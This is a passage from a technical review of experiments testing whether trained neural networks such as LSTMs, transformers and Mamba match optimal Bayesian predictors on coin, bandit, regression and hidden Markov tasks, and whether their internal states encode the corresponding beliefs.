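The wrong prior does limited harm here because Beta(1,5) gives some weight to every possible rate, so the evidence eventually outweighs it. After 80 heads in 100 flips, the network forecasts 0.76, while the optimal forecast under the flat prior is 0.79. For coins drawn from the flat prior, the network's extra log loss averages 0.42 bits on the first flip and 2.3 bits in total over 20 flips. The average total never exceeds 3.5 bits, however long the sequence.

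Trained networks share the optimal agent's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Genewein and colleagues tested networks trained on PTW or LIN coins on coins with stretches of random length. The LIN networks performed much like the exact LIN predictor, which is not optimal for the new coins. The PTW networks did slightly better than exact PTW, and those that had matched it most closely in the original test seemed the least robust. The extra robustness came from learning the training prior imperfectly.

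Wang and colleagues tested how networks handle wrong priors in two-armed bandits by training them on each of five distributions of payout rates and testing them on all five. The two arms' rates were independent in one distribution and linked in the other four, where they always added up to 1. One of the linked distributions drew the first rate uniformly, and the others used fixed pairs: 10% and 90% ("easy"), 25% and 75% ("medium"), and 40% and 60% ("hard"). Networks trained on linked arms did worse on independent arms than networks trained on independent ones, and the reverse also held. The priors predict this result because, if the rates add up to 1, knowing that one arm pays 60% of the time means knowing that the other pays 40%, so there is no reason to try the other arm. If the arms are independent, the other might pay 90%.

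Networks trained on easy or medium pairs also did well on hard pairs, in some cases marginally better than networks trained on hard pairs. All four linked distributions have the same optimal strategy, so a network that learns it from easy pairs needs nothing new for hard ones. A success on arm 1 and a failure on arm 2 are equally strong evidence that arm 1 is better, so the agent learns the same amount from either arm and should always pull the one the evidence favours. Training on hard pairs transferred poorly to the other linked tasks, which is more telling because it shows that those networks had not learned the shared strategy. If they had, they would have been optimal on all four tasks, and no other network could have beaten them on hard pairs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the original problem may explain the poor transfer.

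### Few training tasks

More evidence does not always correct a wrong prior. Suppose an experimenter trains a network on only four coins, with heads rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each equally often. The forecaster with the lowest training loss then gives each of these rates a prior probability of 1/4 and every other rate zero. After heads, tails, heads, it forecasts 0.58, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.6 that a flat prior gives. After twenty heads in a row, its forecast is still just under 0.8, while the flat prior gives 0.95. On a coin that lands heads 95% of the time, the four-coin forecaster would keep losing about 0.14 bits per flip relative to a forecaster that knew the true rate, no matter how many flips it saw.

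*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this forecaster the memorising predictor. The paper's generalising predictor is also Bayesian and differs only in its prior, which is the whole distribution from which the experimenter drew the training tasks. The distinction matters when a network is given the same tasks repeatedly, so it hardly arises for Mikulik and colleagues, who drew a new hidden rate for every episode.

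Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it stops behaving like the memorising predictor. Each task was a linear regression in which the hidden fact is a list of eight weights. The network receives up to 16 examples, each consisting of eight input numbers and a noisy weighted sum of them, and predicts the sum for each new input. The experimenters drew a fixed set of weight lists from a normal distribution, trained the network on fresh examples from those lists, and tested it on the old lists and on new ones. Both Bayesian predictors have exact formulas in this setting. The generalising one is ridge regression, a standard method that pulls the estimated weights towards zero.

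With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor and was optimal on those tasks but poor on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and with somewhat more than 16,000 tasks it solved new ones about as well as possible. At that point the memorising predictor was still much worse than ridge regression on new tasks, so the network was not doing well merely because its training tasks covered the space of possible tasks.

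When the number of training tasks was below a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 (16,384 and 32,768), training on more examples per task made the network more like the memorising predictor. Above the threshold, it made the network more like ridge regression, even though the network kept seeing the same finite set of tasks.

This second result conflicts with a simple reading of the proof that training leads to the Bayesian answer. By that proof, the memorising predictor has the lowest training loss. Above the threshold, the network's training loss was higher than that minimum, and Raventós and colleagues conclude that its ability to solve new tasks depends on this gap. They call its behaviour "non-Bayesian" because it departs from the optimum for the training set. But it is very close to Bayesian for the normal distribution from which the training tasks were drawn, so a network can end up with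 a different prior from the one its training data literally contain.

One possible explanation is that the network cannot store thousands of tasks precisely and remembers a blurred version of each. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the memorising predictor's prior by the amount that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better. Capacity does seem to matter, however. A smaller transformer crossed over at between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered it. With 16 and 32 weights per task instead of 8, the threshold rose to roughly 2^15 and 2^16, a modest increase given how much faster the space of possible tasks grows.

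Wurgaft and colleagues found the same two kinds of behaviour in a task closer to coin prediction. Each urn contains balls of eight types in hidden proportions, drawn from a flat prior, and a transformer predicts each draw from the earlier ones. The setup resembles Mikulik and colleagues' experiment with three-sided dice, but uses a transformer instead of an LSTM, sequences of 128 draws instead of 20, and a fixed set of urns whose number the experimenters varied. The transformer's forecasts were close to the memorising predictor's when there were few urns and close to the generalising predictor's when there were many. With intermediate numbers, the network generalised early in training and memorised later, so a network that predicts new urns well can lose that ability if it keeps training on the old ones.

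Wurgaft and colleagues explain the change by treating training as a Bayesian choice between the two predictors. The memorising predictor fits the training sequences better but is more complex, because it has to encode every urn. Simplicity matters more early in training, when there is little evidence to separate the two, but the better fit outweighs it as evidence accumulates. Adding urns makes the memorising predictor more complex and so delays the switch. They model the network's forecasts as an average of the two predictors' forecasts, weighted by how strongly training favours each. With three adjustable numbers and no access to the weights, the model predicted the transformer's forecasts almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions they had not used to set those numbers. They obtained similar results for regression and for a classification task.

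On this account, if the training tasks are few enough to encode and training lasts long enough for the better fit to justify encoding them, a network acts as if no other tasks existed. An experimenter who tests only on training tasks will miss the problem, because the memorising predictor scores better on them.

The two studies leave open whether the generalising behaviour can last. Wurgaft and colleagues report that the time until a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. A network trained on very many tasks might therefore seem to generalise permanently only because its training ended before the switch. Raventós and colleagues considered this possibility and trained their smaller transformers for four times as long. The threshold did not move, and the networks above it resembled ones trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. This is evidence for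 a lasting difference, but they acknowledge that their training runs were finite, so a later switch remains possible.

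## Do they track the same quantities inside as the optimal agent?

A network can match the optimal agent at forecasting coin flips without counting heads and tails. Mikulik and colleagues adapted a test from theoretical computer science, called simulation, to find out what their trained networks kept in memory. The test looks for a way to translate every state of one machine into a state of another.

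### Simulation, with a coin

Suppose two machines forecast a coin's flips optimally under the flat prior. One, the counter, stores the numbers of heads and tails. The other, the recorder, stores the whole sequence and calculates the forecast from it. Over the first three flips, the counter has 10 possible states and the recorder has 15.

Machine A simulates machine B if a single fixed translation matches each of B's states to one of A's states that gives the same forecast. The machines' new states must still match after both see the same next flip.

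The counter simulates the recorder. The translation turns each sequence into its counts of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads becomes (2, 1). If another head follows, the recorder moves to heads-tails-heads-heads and the counter moves to (3, 1), which is still the translation of the recorder's state. Their forecasts agree throughout.

The recorder does not simulate the counter, because the translation would have to turn the counts (1, 1) into one particular sequence. The counter reaches (1, 1) after both heads-tails and tails-heads, so whichever sequence the translation gives, it is wrong when the other one occurred.

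Two machines are computationally equivalent only if each simulates the other. A network's states can't be translated into the optimal agent's counts of heads and tails if the network has lost information that determines those counts. For example, a network that stores only the last flip is in the same state after heads as after tails-heads, but the counts are (1, 0) in the first case and (1, 1) in the second. Counts can't be translated into the network's states if the network separates histories that the optimal agent treats as the same. The states of a network that records every flip can always be translated into counts, even if the network looks up each forecast in a giant table, so being able to translate states into counts doesn't by itself show that a network counts.

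### Measuring how well a translation fits

A real network's memory is a list of decimal numbers, and its states will never exactly match the optimal agent's. Mikulik and colleagues therefore measured how closely a translation between the two sets of states works. They call this approximate simulation.

The researchers fed both agents the same histories and recorded their states. A coin-prediction network's memory has 64 numbers, while the optimal agent needs only two counts, so they reduced the network's memory to two numbers by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the states vary most. For bandits with yes/no rewards, they reduced the network's 512 numbers to four. They then trained another small network, with three hidden layers, to translate one agent's reduced states into the other's. They used 500 episodes to train this network and 500 new ones to test it.

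The state error is the average squared difference between the translated states and the other agent's actual states. The researchers rescaled the states so that every direction had the same variance, so a translation that ignored its input would have an error of about 1. The output error is the difference between what the original agent does and what the other agent does from the translated state. To get an output from a state translated into the network, the researchers set the main components to the translated values and all the others to their averages, then ran the network from there.

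The table gives median errors across ten trained networks, with those for untrained networks in brackets. Output errors are KL divergences for the coin and dice tasks, and differences in reward for the bandit tasks.

| Task | State error, network to optimum | Output error, network to optimum | State error, optimum to network | Output error, optimum to network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coin, Beta(1,1) | 0.031 (0.343) | 0.0006 (0.162) | 0.015 (0.209) | 0.030 (0.152) |
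| Coin, Beta(1/2,1/2) | 0.025 (0.350) | 0.0008 (0.356) | 0.014 (0.153) | 0.088 (0.242) |
| Coin, Beta(1,5) | 0.023 (0.445) | 0.0002 (0.419) | 0.010 (0.326) | 0.156 (0.289) |
| Three-sided die, flat prior | 0.014 (0.091) | 0.001 (0.194) | 0.005 (0.085) | 0.010 (0.176) |
| Yes/no bandit, flat priors | 0.023 (0.036) | 0.002 (0.114) | 0.021 (0.061) | 0.104 (0.045) |
| Normal-reward bandit, wide prior | 0.038 (0.061) | 0.011 (0.419) | 0.018 (0.052) | 0.430 (0.438) |

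The optimal agent simulates the trained networks with small state and output errors, but the networks often simulate the optimal agent poorly. When the networks do the simulating, the output error is about 50 times larger for coins with a flat prior and several hundred times larger for coins with a Beta(1,5) prior.

These coin errors appear to be in nats per flip, because the untrained networks score close to a forecaster that always predicts one half. The trained network has an error of 0.156 when it runs on implanted states. On the same scale, a forecaster that ignored the flips and always predicted 1/6, the mean of the Beta(1,5) prior, would do better, with an error of about 0.036.

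In the bandits, training did not noticeably reduce this error. Its median went from 0.045 to 0.104 in the yes/no bandit with flat priors, and from 0.438 to 0.430 in the normal-reward bandit with the wider prior. The other two bandits showed no clear improvement either.

### Why the translation fails in one direction

Mikulik and colleagues suspect that their networks retain some information about the order of flips, and so distinguish heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads, because they have not fully learned that order is irrelevant. The network's memory would then be a sufficient statistic but not a minimal one. A translation from counts to network states gives only one state for two heads and one tail, and the state with the lowest squared error is the average of the network's different states for those counts. The network may never be in that average state during normal use, and may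 forecast poorly from it.

The state errors suggest a further cause. For Beta(1,5), the counts predict the network's position along its two main directions with an error of only 0.010, so the order of the flips barely affects that position. Unless the output is extremely sensitive to small errors, most of the failure must come from the other 62 directions, which the implant sets to their averages. Those directions hold only about 4% of the variance, but the output may depend heavily on them.

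They may contain the order of the flips, which would support the researchers' explanation, but they may also contain information about the counts. If the network arranges its states for different counts on a curved surface, two straight directions cannot fully describe that surface, and the implant flattens it. Even a network that stored only the counts would then fail the output test. Translating the counts into all 64 numbers would help separate the two explanations, because the counts would fully determine the state of a network that stored nothing else, however curved the surface.

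The paper's conclusion calls fully trained networks and optimal agents "computationally equivalent", although its discussion says this holds only to a large extent. Kuo and colleagues read the same results as evidence that the representations are not equivalent. Their reading fits the definition better, since equivalence requires that the network and the optimal agent can each simulate the other.

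### The reservoir effect

Untrained bandit networks do surprisingly well on one part of the test, the state error for translating the network into the optimal agent. With flat priors, this error is 0.036 before training and 0.023 after. When the arms have Beta(2,1) and Beta(1,2) priors, the untrained networks have a lower median error than the trained ones, 0.028 compared with 0.040. A translation can recover the counts of successes and failures from a network's memory even before the network has learned anything about bandits.

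Mikulik and colleagues attribute this to a reservoir effect. A large recurrent network with random weights is likely to produce a different sequence of memory states for each history, so its memory keeps a record of all its past inputs even without training.

A decoder can recover the number of heads and tails from a network's memory even if the network never counts them. For example, the memory could be a single number that starts at 0.5. At each coin flip, the network halves the number, then adds 0.5 if the coin landed heads. Heads-tails-heads takes the memory to 0.75, 0.375 and 0.6875, while tails-heads-heads takes it to 0.25, 0.625 and 0.8125. Every sequence ends at a different number, so the memory contains the full record. A flexible decoder can learn that 0.6875 and 0.8125 both mean two heads and one tail, but the decoder then does the counting. It would work just as well if the network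 ignored its memory and always forecast a one-half chance of heads.

This weakens the evidence from the bandits considerably. If a translation can recover the counts from almost any large network, the optimal agent will make the optimal choice from the translated state, and a network that plays nearly optimally will make a choice of about the same value. The output error will therefore be small however the network uses its memory. So the good match in this direction adds little to the finding that the networks earn nearly as much reward as the optimal agent.

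The match is more informative for coins, where training reduced the state error from 0.343 to 0.031 under the flat prior. The counts became much easier to recover from the network's two main directions. However, two directions already held 98% of the variance in the untrained coin networks, compared with 94% in the trained ones, so training did not cause that concentration.

A conference reviewer of Mikulik and colleagues' paper had a related objection. The reviewer could not tell whether the structural results came from the agents or from the expressive network that translated between them, and suggested adding an agent that sees only the last few observations. If that agent passed the same tests, the tests would not be measuring accumulated evidence. The reviewer raised the paper's score after the researchers replied. The final paper includes agents with short windows but compares only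 their performance, not their internal states.

### Information that a network holds and information that it uses

Recovering a quantity from a network's internal state is called decoding. A decoder can succeed because the network's forecasts depend on that quantity, or because the quantity can be computed from other information in the network's memory. Restricting the decoder to simple formulas makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, if a network stored each coin flip as a separate 0 or 1, a decoder that could only add would still recover the number of heads.

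Changing a network's state can directly test whether it uses the counts encoded there. Suppose a network has seen heads, tails, heads and forecasts a 0.6 chance of heads. An experimenter changes only the part of its state that decodes as two heads and one tail, so that it decodes as one head and two tails. If the network bases its forecast on that part, the forecast should drop to 0.4. If another head follows, the next forecast should be 0.5, whereas an unaltered network would give 0.67. If the forecast stays at 0.6 after the change, the network must be basing it on something else.

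The implants of Mikulik and colleagues are already a demanding kind of intervention, because they replace the network's whole state. A good forecast from an implanted state would be strong evidence that the network reads the counts as the translation represents them. A bad forecast is harder to interpret, since the implant may have put the network in a state that no history produces. The output test also checks only one output at a time, without running the network for several flips from an implanted state to see whether it updates the implanted counts correctly.

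Another reviewer thought the failure to translate optimal states into network states deserved more attention. The reviewer suggested that the networks might have learned spurious patterns in the training data and that the difference could affect their behaviour on new tasks.

### Training an agent to predict as well as to earn

Kuo and colleagues tested whether also training an agent to predict makes its internal states more like the optimal agent's. Their standard agent has a recurrent layer of 256 units, a narrow bottleneck layer (eight numbers in the two-armed bandits), and a small network that chooses the arm. Reward trains all three parts. The predictive agent has the same layers, but its recurrent layer and bottleneck learn only by predicting the next observation and reward. A penalty discourages large changes in the bottleneck from one step to the next, since a Bayesian agent forms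 each new belief by updating the previous one. Reward trains only the network that chooses the arm. These additions made training take about 30–40% longer.

One task is a two-armed bandit with flat priors and 40 pulls. The optimal agent's state has four numbers, the total pulls and the rewarded pulls on each arm. Three other two-armed bandits last 300 pulls and have payout rates that shift. In the simplest of these, each arm is either good, paying 90% of the time, or bad, paying 10% of the time. Before each new pull, each arm has a 10% chance of switching. The optimal agent's state is the probability that each arm is currently good.

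If an arm is equally likely to be good or bad and then pays out, the probability that it is good rises to 0.9. Because the arm may switch before the next pull, that probability falls to 0.82. If the agent then leaves the arm alone, it falls to 0.76 and keeps drifting towards 0.5. The Gittins theorem does not cover arms that change while the agent leaves them alone, so the researchers divided the possible beliefs into a grid and solved the problem by dynamic programming.

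To decode these beliefs, they fitted flexible translations in both directions, as Mikulik and colleagues had, and tested them on new episodes. But they let the optimal agent generate the histories, so the comparison covers the situations that arise in optimal play. The table gives the state errors for the bandit with fixed rates and two versions of the shifting bandit. In the "unequal" version, one arm switches between 10% and 90% and the other between 40% and 60%.

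| Bandit and direction of translation | Standard, bottleneck | Predictive, bottleneck | Standard, recurrent layer | Predictive, recurrent layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rates, network to optimum | 0.054 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| Fixed rates, optimum to network | 0.054 | 0.008 | 0.114 | 0.214 |
| Shifting, network to optimum | 0.0019 | 0.0021 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Shifting, optimum to network | 0.024 | 0.011 | 0.103 | 0.049 |
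| Shifting, unequal, network to optimum | 0.0034 | 0.0093 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| Shifting, unequal, optimum to network | 0.035 | 0.015 | 0.105 | 0.049 |

The optimal agent's beliefs were easy to decode from both agents. In the shifting bandit with unequal arms, decoding worked better from the standard agent's bottleneck. The predictive agent's advantage was mainly in the reverse mapping, which predicts the bottleneck's state from the beliefs. Its error there was less than half the standard agent's on all three tasks. This suggests that its bottleneck holds less information that the optimal agent would discard. Having a bottleneck does not by itself explain the difference, because both agents have one of the same size.

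With fixed rates, the predictive agent's recurrent layer is further from the optimal agent's states (error 0.214) than the standard agent's is (0.114), so the improvement does not extend to the whole network. Errors in this direction also depend on the scale of the network's states, so differences between agents or layers are hard to interpret unless the researchers first put the states on a common scale.

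Better representations did not noticeably increase reward on these bandits. Both agents came close to the optimal reward with fixed rates and in all three shifting versions. The standard agents are therefore further examples of good performance without compact internal beliefs.

Reward did differ on harder tasks. Only the predictive agent solved the bandit with an informative arm described earlier. The standard agent learned to pull that arm first but did not consistently use the information it gave. The error in translating optimal beliefs into the bottleneck was 0.51 for the standard agent and 0.02 for the predictive one.

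The other case was a version of the Tiger task, in which the agent must choose between two doors. One hides a treasure worth 10, and the other hides a tiger that brings a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for the tiger at a penalty of 1, but what it hears may be wrong. Both agents came close to the optimum in the easier versions. When the tiger could move and listening was 70% accurate, only the predictive agent came close.

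Kuo and colleagues also tested generalisation, as the reviewer of the earlier study had wanted. They trained agents on the moving tiger with 70% accurate listening, then tested them with 80% accuracy and no further training. The predictive agent averaged −15.9 and the standard agent −25.6. In the bandit with the informative arm, they trained agents on games in which the best arm was always one of the first five, then switched to games in which it was one of the next five. The predictive agent adapted much faster.

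These results fit the view that compact beliefs help an agent learn and generalise, but they do not isolate the beliefs as the cause. The predictive agent learns from every observation and reward, which gives it much more feedback than reward alone. That feedback could improve its play and its internal states separately. When the researchers removed the penalty on large changes in the bottleneck, beliefs became much harder to decode in the informative-arm bandit, where the error rose from 0.0008 to 0.24. Training the recurrent layer on reward as well did not improve the representations. These tests show which parts of the training affect the representations. To test whether the representations cause the better play, researchers would need to change the decoded beliefs in a trained agent and observe its choices.

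### Belief-state geometry in transformers

A transformer has the whole record in its input, so it does not need to carry a running belief from one step to the next. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) still looked for such beliefs in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a transformer keeps for each position in its input and modifies at each layer.

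Researchers trained small transformers to predict sequences from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a hidden state that changes at random and affects which symbol appears next. The optimal predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state. After each symbol, it multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state produces that symbol and moves to each possible next state, adds up the results for each next state, and rescales the totals so they sum to 1.

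One of their examples repeats the pattern "0, then 1, then a random bit". An observer who does not know where in the pattern the sequence started, and sees 0 then 1, can be sure that the random bit comes next, so the chance of another 1 is one half. If the observer instead sees 1 then 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to come next, so the chance of a 1 is again one half. But if a 1 does follow, the symbol after it is certain to be 0 in the first case and random in the second. The two beliefs give the same forecast for the next symbol but different forecasts for the one after, so a good predictor has to distinguish them.

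Shai and colleagues used a linear formula to read the beliefs out of the transformer. They estimated each probability as a weighted sum of the residual numbers plus a constant, using ordinary linear regression to find the weights. This formula can do far less calculation itself than the three-layer translations used for recurrent networks.

Their first process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. Each belief is three probabilities, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. The beliefs reached by different sequences form a fractal. The linear formula recovered this fractal from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final layer.

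Several controls make it unlikely that the regression created the pattern. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the error fell as the transformer's forecasts improved. A formula fitted to 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the formula placed every point near the centre of the triangle. The comparison across training is especially useful because in the recurrent bandit networks the beliefs were already easy to decode before training.

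In Mess3, however, different beliefs also tend to give different forecasts, so a transformer that represented only its next forecast could produce much the same picture. The researchers ruled this out with a second process, which generates two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, then repeats. An observer can hold 36 possible beliefs about the state of this process, many of which give the same forecast. The researchers measured the distances between the transformer's representations of these beliefs. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in the measured distances (R² = 0.95), while distances between the next forecasts accounted for only 31%.

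For this process, no single layer contained the full set of beliefs in linear form. The researchers could recover them only by combining the activations from all layers. They had expected the final layer to lose some distinctions, since that layer is used only to make the next forecast. But their linear formula combines activations that no single step in the transformer uses together.

A successful linear readout therefore shows that the transformer contains information equivalent to the posterior, in a form that needs little further calculation. It does not show how the transformer computed that information or whether its later forecasts depend on it. Shai and colleagues say they did not test for Bayesian updating and do not know whether the transformers contain a circuit that performs it.

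A failed readout would not show that the posterior is missing either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bits-and-a-comparison task perfectly, though its beliefs do not have this linear form. Good prediction on this task therefore does not require a linear layout, so finding one in trained transformers is evidence about what training produces. Shai and colleagues also point to a hackathon project that found the same geometry in recurrent networks.

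The processes in these experiments had only three to five hidden states, all known to the researchers. A coin whose bias can take any value between 0 and 1 has infinitely many, although the counts of heads and tails are enough to describe the belief about its bias. Shai and colleagues expect their account to extend to tasks in which the hidden fact stays fixed throughout a sequence, as the coin's bias does, but they did not test one.

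## Which architectures pass, and on which kinds of inference?

Transformers came close to optimal on every kind of inference that Agarwal and colleagues tried, while LSTMs did so on only one. LSTMs predict coin flips and play short bandit games almost perfectly, so their failures on other tasks may reveal kinds of inference that coin and bandit tasks don't test.

### Four wind tunnels

The simplest of the four tasks is the bijection task, a secret pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. The network sees the pairs one at a time and forecasts each output before seeing it. No two inputs share an output, so the best forecast rules out the outputs already used and gives the rest equal probability. A transformer with 2.7 million weights had an average entropy error of 0.003 bits on 2,000 new bijections.

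In the hidden Markov task, every sequence comes from a new process with five hidden states and five symbols. Each sequence starts with a header that gives the probabilities of moving between states and of each state producing each symbol. The optimal predictor uses these probabilities to update its belief about the hidden state after every symbol. Shai and colleagues also used hidden Markov models, but they trained each transformer on a single process, so it could store that process's probabilities in its weights.

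The regression task, which has three hidden weights and six examples, resembles that of Raventós and colleagues, except that the network must give a probability distribution for the next sum. In the recall task, the network reads 16 cue-target pairs and must then name the targets for three cues.

Agarwal and colleagues sort the tasks by the operation each one requires. The bijection task requires accumulation, which means adding up evidence about a fixed hidden fact. The hidden Markov task also requires transport, which means updating a belief as the hidden fact changes. The recall task requires binding, which means retrieving a stored item by its content.

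The comparison covered four designs. Mamba is a recurrent network in which the current input controls how the memory changes. The feedforward network receives the whole record at once but has neither memory nor attention.

| Network | Bijection, entropy error (bits) | Hidden Markov, entropy error (bits) | Recall accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
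| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| Feedforward | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

The recall task has 256 possible targets, so random guessing would be right 0.4% of the time, and the LSTM did no better. Mamba needed 30 passes through the training data to reach 97.8% accuracy, while the transformer reached 100% after 12. The regression comparison covers only the transformer, whose KL divergence from the optimum was 0.034 nats, and a feedforward network, whose divergence was 0.22 nats.

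The feedforward network seems to have learned nothing on the bijection task. Its entropy error is 1.85 bits, the same as a forecaster that always gives all 20 symbols equal probability would have if the 19 inputs in a sequence were drawn at random with repeats allowed. Agarwal and colleagues describe the task as one in which inputs never repeat, but they also report results for repeated inputs.

### Why LSTMs pass one test and fail two

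An LSTM needs to keep only two counts for a coin and four for a two-armed bandit with fixed payout rates. For the bijection task with no repeated inputs, it needs a list of which of the 20 outputs have been used. Agarwal and colleagues call these static sufficient statistics because they change only when new evidence is added. In the hidden Markov task, the belief also changes between observations, because the hidden state may have moved. In the recall task, the network has to keep all 16 pairs because any cue may come up. On this account, LSTMs can accumulate evidence but cannot update a belief to reflect changes in the hidden state or retrieve a stored pair from its cue.

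Other experiments count against such a general conclusion. The LSTMs of Genewein and colleagues almost perfectly matched the exact predictor on some coins whose bias changed without warning, and the recurrent agents of Kuo and colleagues came close to the best possible reward on bandits whose arms switched between good and bad. Both tasks require a belief that changes over time, but the rules of change were the same in every episode, so training could build them into the weights. In the wind tunnel, the network has to read new rules from the header and apply them at every step. The LSTM may have failed at using rules it had just received, rather than at transporting beliefs in general.

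The bijection result also suggests that LSTMs can do some retrieval. If inputs repeat in the way the feedforward network's score implies, about a third are repeats, and the right answer to a repeat is the partner shown earlier. An LSTM with an average error of 0.009 bits must put almost all its probability on one answer for each repeat, and training with log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. So it had probably learned to look up partners among 20 symbols, although it could not do so among 256 cues.

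Tuning also affects how well an architecture performs. On the hidden Markov task, the transformer in the table has an error of 0.049 bits, but another of nearly the same size, which the researchers had optimised for that task, has an error of 0.000075 bits. The two transformers' errors differ by a factor of 650, whereas the LSTM's error is only about eight times that of the transformer in the table. The LSTM's result was stable across five training runs, so unlucky starting weights are unlikely to explain its higher error, but a different training procedure might still reduce it. Agarwal and colleagues accept that their comparison shows what each design achieved under standard training, not the best it could achieve.

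The networks' internal states differ in line with their scores. In Mamba's final layer, the states form five clusters according to which hidden state is most likely, and a linear formula accounts for 40% of the variation in the optimal belief's entropy. In the LSTM's final layer, 92% of the variance lies along a single direction, and a linear formula accounts for only 0.4% of the variation in entropy. The LSTM therefore seems not to hold the belief in any easily readable form, whereas the recurrent bandit agents discussed earlier held readable beliefs even where the task did not require them.

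### Is the inference exact?

Agarwal and colleagues say that small transformers perform exact Bayesian inference in these tasks, meaning that the networks' forecasts match the posterior predictive. They limit the claim to filtering (tracking a hidden state) and eliminating hypotheses, but the bijection task is weak evidence even for this limited claim.

An ideal Bayesian starts that task with equal belief in all 2.4 × 10^18 matchings, discards those that conflict with each new pair, and averages the forecasts of the rest. For a new input, the result is uniform over the unused outputs. A network can get the same answer by crossing off used outputs and sharing the probability equally among the others, without representing any matching as a whole. If inputs can repeat, it also needs to copy the earlier answer. A network could therefore use a short rule to solve the task even though there are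 too many matchings to memorise.

Recall offers even less evidence of Bayesian reasoning. The answer is certain once the cue appears, so 100% accuracy shows only that the network can find a stored item.

The exclusion objection applies only partly to regression. Ridge regression, which need not be understood as Bayesian, gives the best single guess for the next sum. But the network must also output how uncertain that guess is, and the right amount of uncertainty depends on which inputs the six examples covered. The transformer's divergence of 0.034 nats on this task is small but not close to zero, so "exact" is too strong.

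The objection applies least to the hidden Markov task. Evidence rarely rules out a state completely, so a good forecast has to combine the header's probabilities with the recent symbols in the right proportions. When Agarwal and colleagues renamed the hidden states in the header, which leaves the process unchanged, the transformer's errors stayed nearly the same.

It is less clear that the transformer updates a belief step by step. The researchers trained it on sequences of 20 symbols and tested it on longer ones. They also trained a version with no attention in its top two layers.

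| Sequence length | Full transformer, entropy error (bits) | No attention in top two layers, entropy error (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 (as in training) | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.555 |
| 50 | 0.0288 | 1.79 |

The second network would pass almost any test at the length used in training, but by 50 symbols its error is close to the maximum, since a forecast over five options has an entropy of at most 2.32 bits. A near-perfect score at the training length is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned the general procedure.

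The full transformer does much better, and its errors grow smoothly, with no jump at the twenty-first symbol. Agarwal and colleagues take this as strong evidence of a recursive algorithm that works at any position. But the transition probabilities here are random, so an observation usually has little influence on the best forecast after about ten steps. A network that combined only the most recent symbols could produce similar results. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* cites earlier findings that transformers tend to learn shortcuts for step-by-step processes instead of imitating each step.

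### Choosing between kinds of rule

That study, from July 2026, sets a task that a network cannot solve by crossing off used outputs. Before each sequence, a fair coin toss picks one of two kinds of rule for mapping the numbers 0 to 15 onto each other. One kind is a rotation, which adds the same amount to every input and wraps round after 15, so there are only 16 rotations. The other kind is an arbitrary one-to-one matching, of which there are about 2 × 10^13. The network has to infer both the kind of rule and the rule itself.

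Suppose the first pair is 3 and 8. Any first output has a probability of 1/16 under both kinds of rule, so this pair favours neither. But if the rule is a rotation, it must add 5, which determines every later output. Under an arbitrary matching, the second output fits that rotation with probability 1/15, and the third with probability 1/14. Three consistent pairs are therefore 15 × 14 = 210 times as probable under a rotation as under an arbitrary matching. This ratio, called the Bayes factor, raises the probability of a rotation from 0.5 to 210/211, or about 0.995.

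The best forecast then gives the rotation's next output a probability of 0.996. A network that only ruled out outputs already used would give it 1/13, or about 0.08. If a later pair breaks the pattern, the probability of a rotation immediately drops to zero.

A transformer with 2.8 million weights learned this task well when the same token always stood for the same number. Its entropy error was 0.12 bits, and its implied probability of a rotation was off by 0.04 on average. It also ruled out a rotation as soon as a pair contradicted it. For the first 80,000 training steps of one run, however, it only excluded outputs that had already been used, and then it suddenly began to recognise rotations.

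The researchers then relabelled the symbols at random in every sequence and gave the new order in a header. An ideal Bayesian who could read the header would do just as well as before, but the transformer's error was 1.28 bits. On this mix of sequences, a network that only excluded used outputs would have an error of about 1.27 bits, so the transformer had evidently learned only to exclude them.

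Making the network larger did not help with relabelling. The error was still 1.17 bits at 316 million weights, 112 times the original size. Training a 25-million-weight network for more than three times as long made no difference either. With fixed tokens, the error fell to 0.008 bits at 25 million weights and 0.005 at 152 million.

As a control, the researchers relabelled the symbols once and kept the new labels for all sequences. The error was then 0.009 bits. The network's success with numbers thus depended on tokens keeping their meaning from one sequence to the next, not on their being numbers. A network that starts with random weights has no information that the token "7" is a number, so fixed relabelling gives it essentially the same task as before. The difference between 0.12 and 0.009 bits therefore probably comes from training, and tenfold differences between single results should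 not be given much weight.

Further tests help locate the transformer's failure on the relabelled version. A transformer trained only to translate symbols back into numbers with the header reached 100% accuracy within 1,500 steps. Another, trained to translate a symbol, add a given amount and translate the result back, reached only 18.6% after 150,000 steps, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In the full task, replacing the header with a wrong one didn't change the error, so the network was not using it. This resembles the LSTM's difficulty with a new set of probabilities in each header. Transformers could use the header in the hidden Markov task, so the problem lies in what the network must do with the header's contents.

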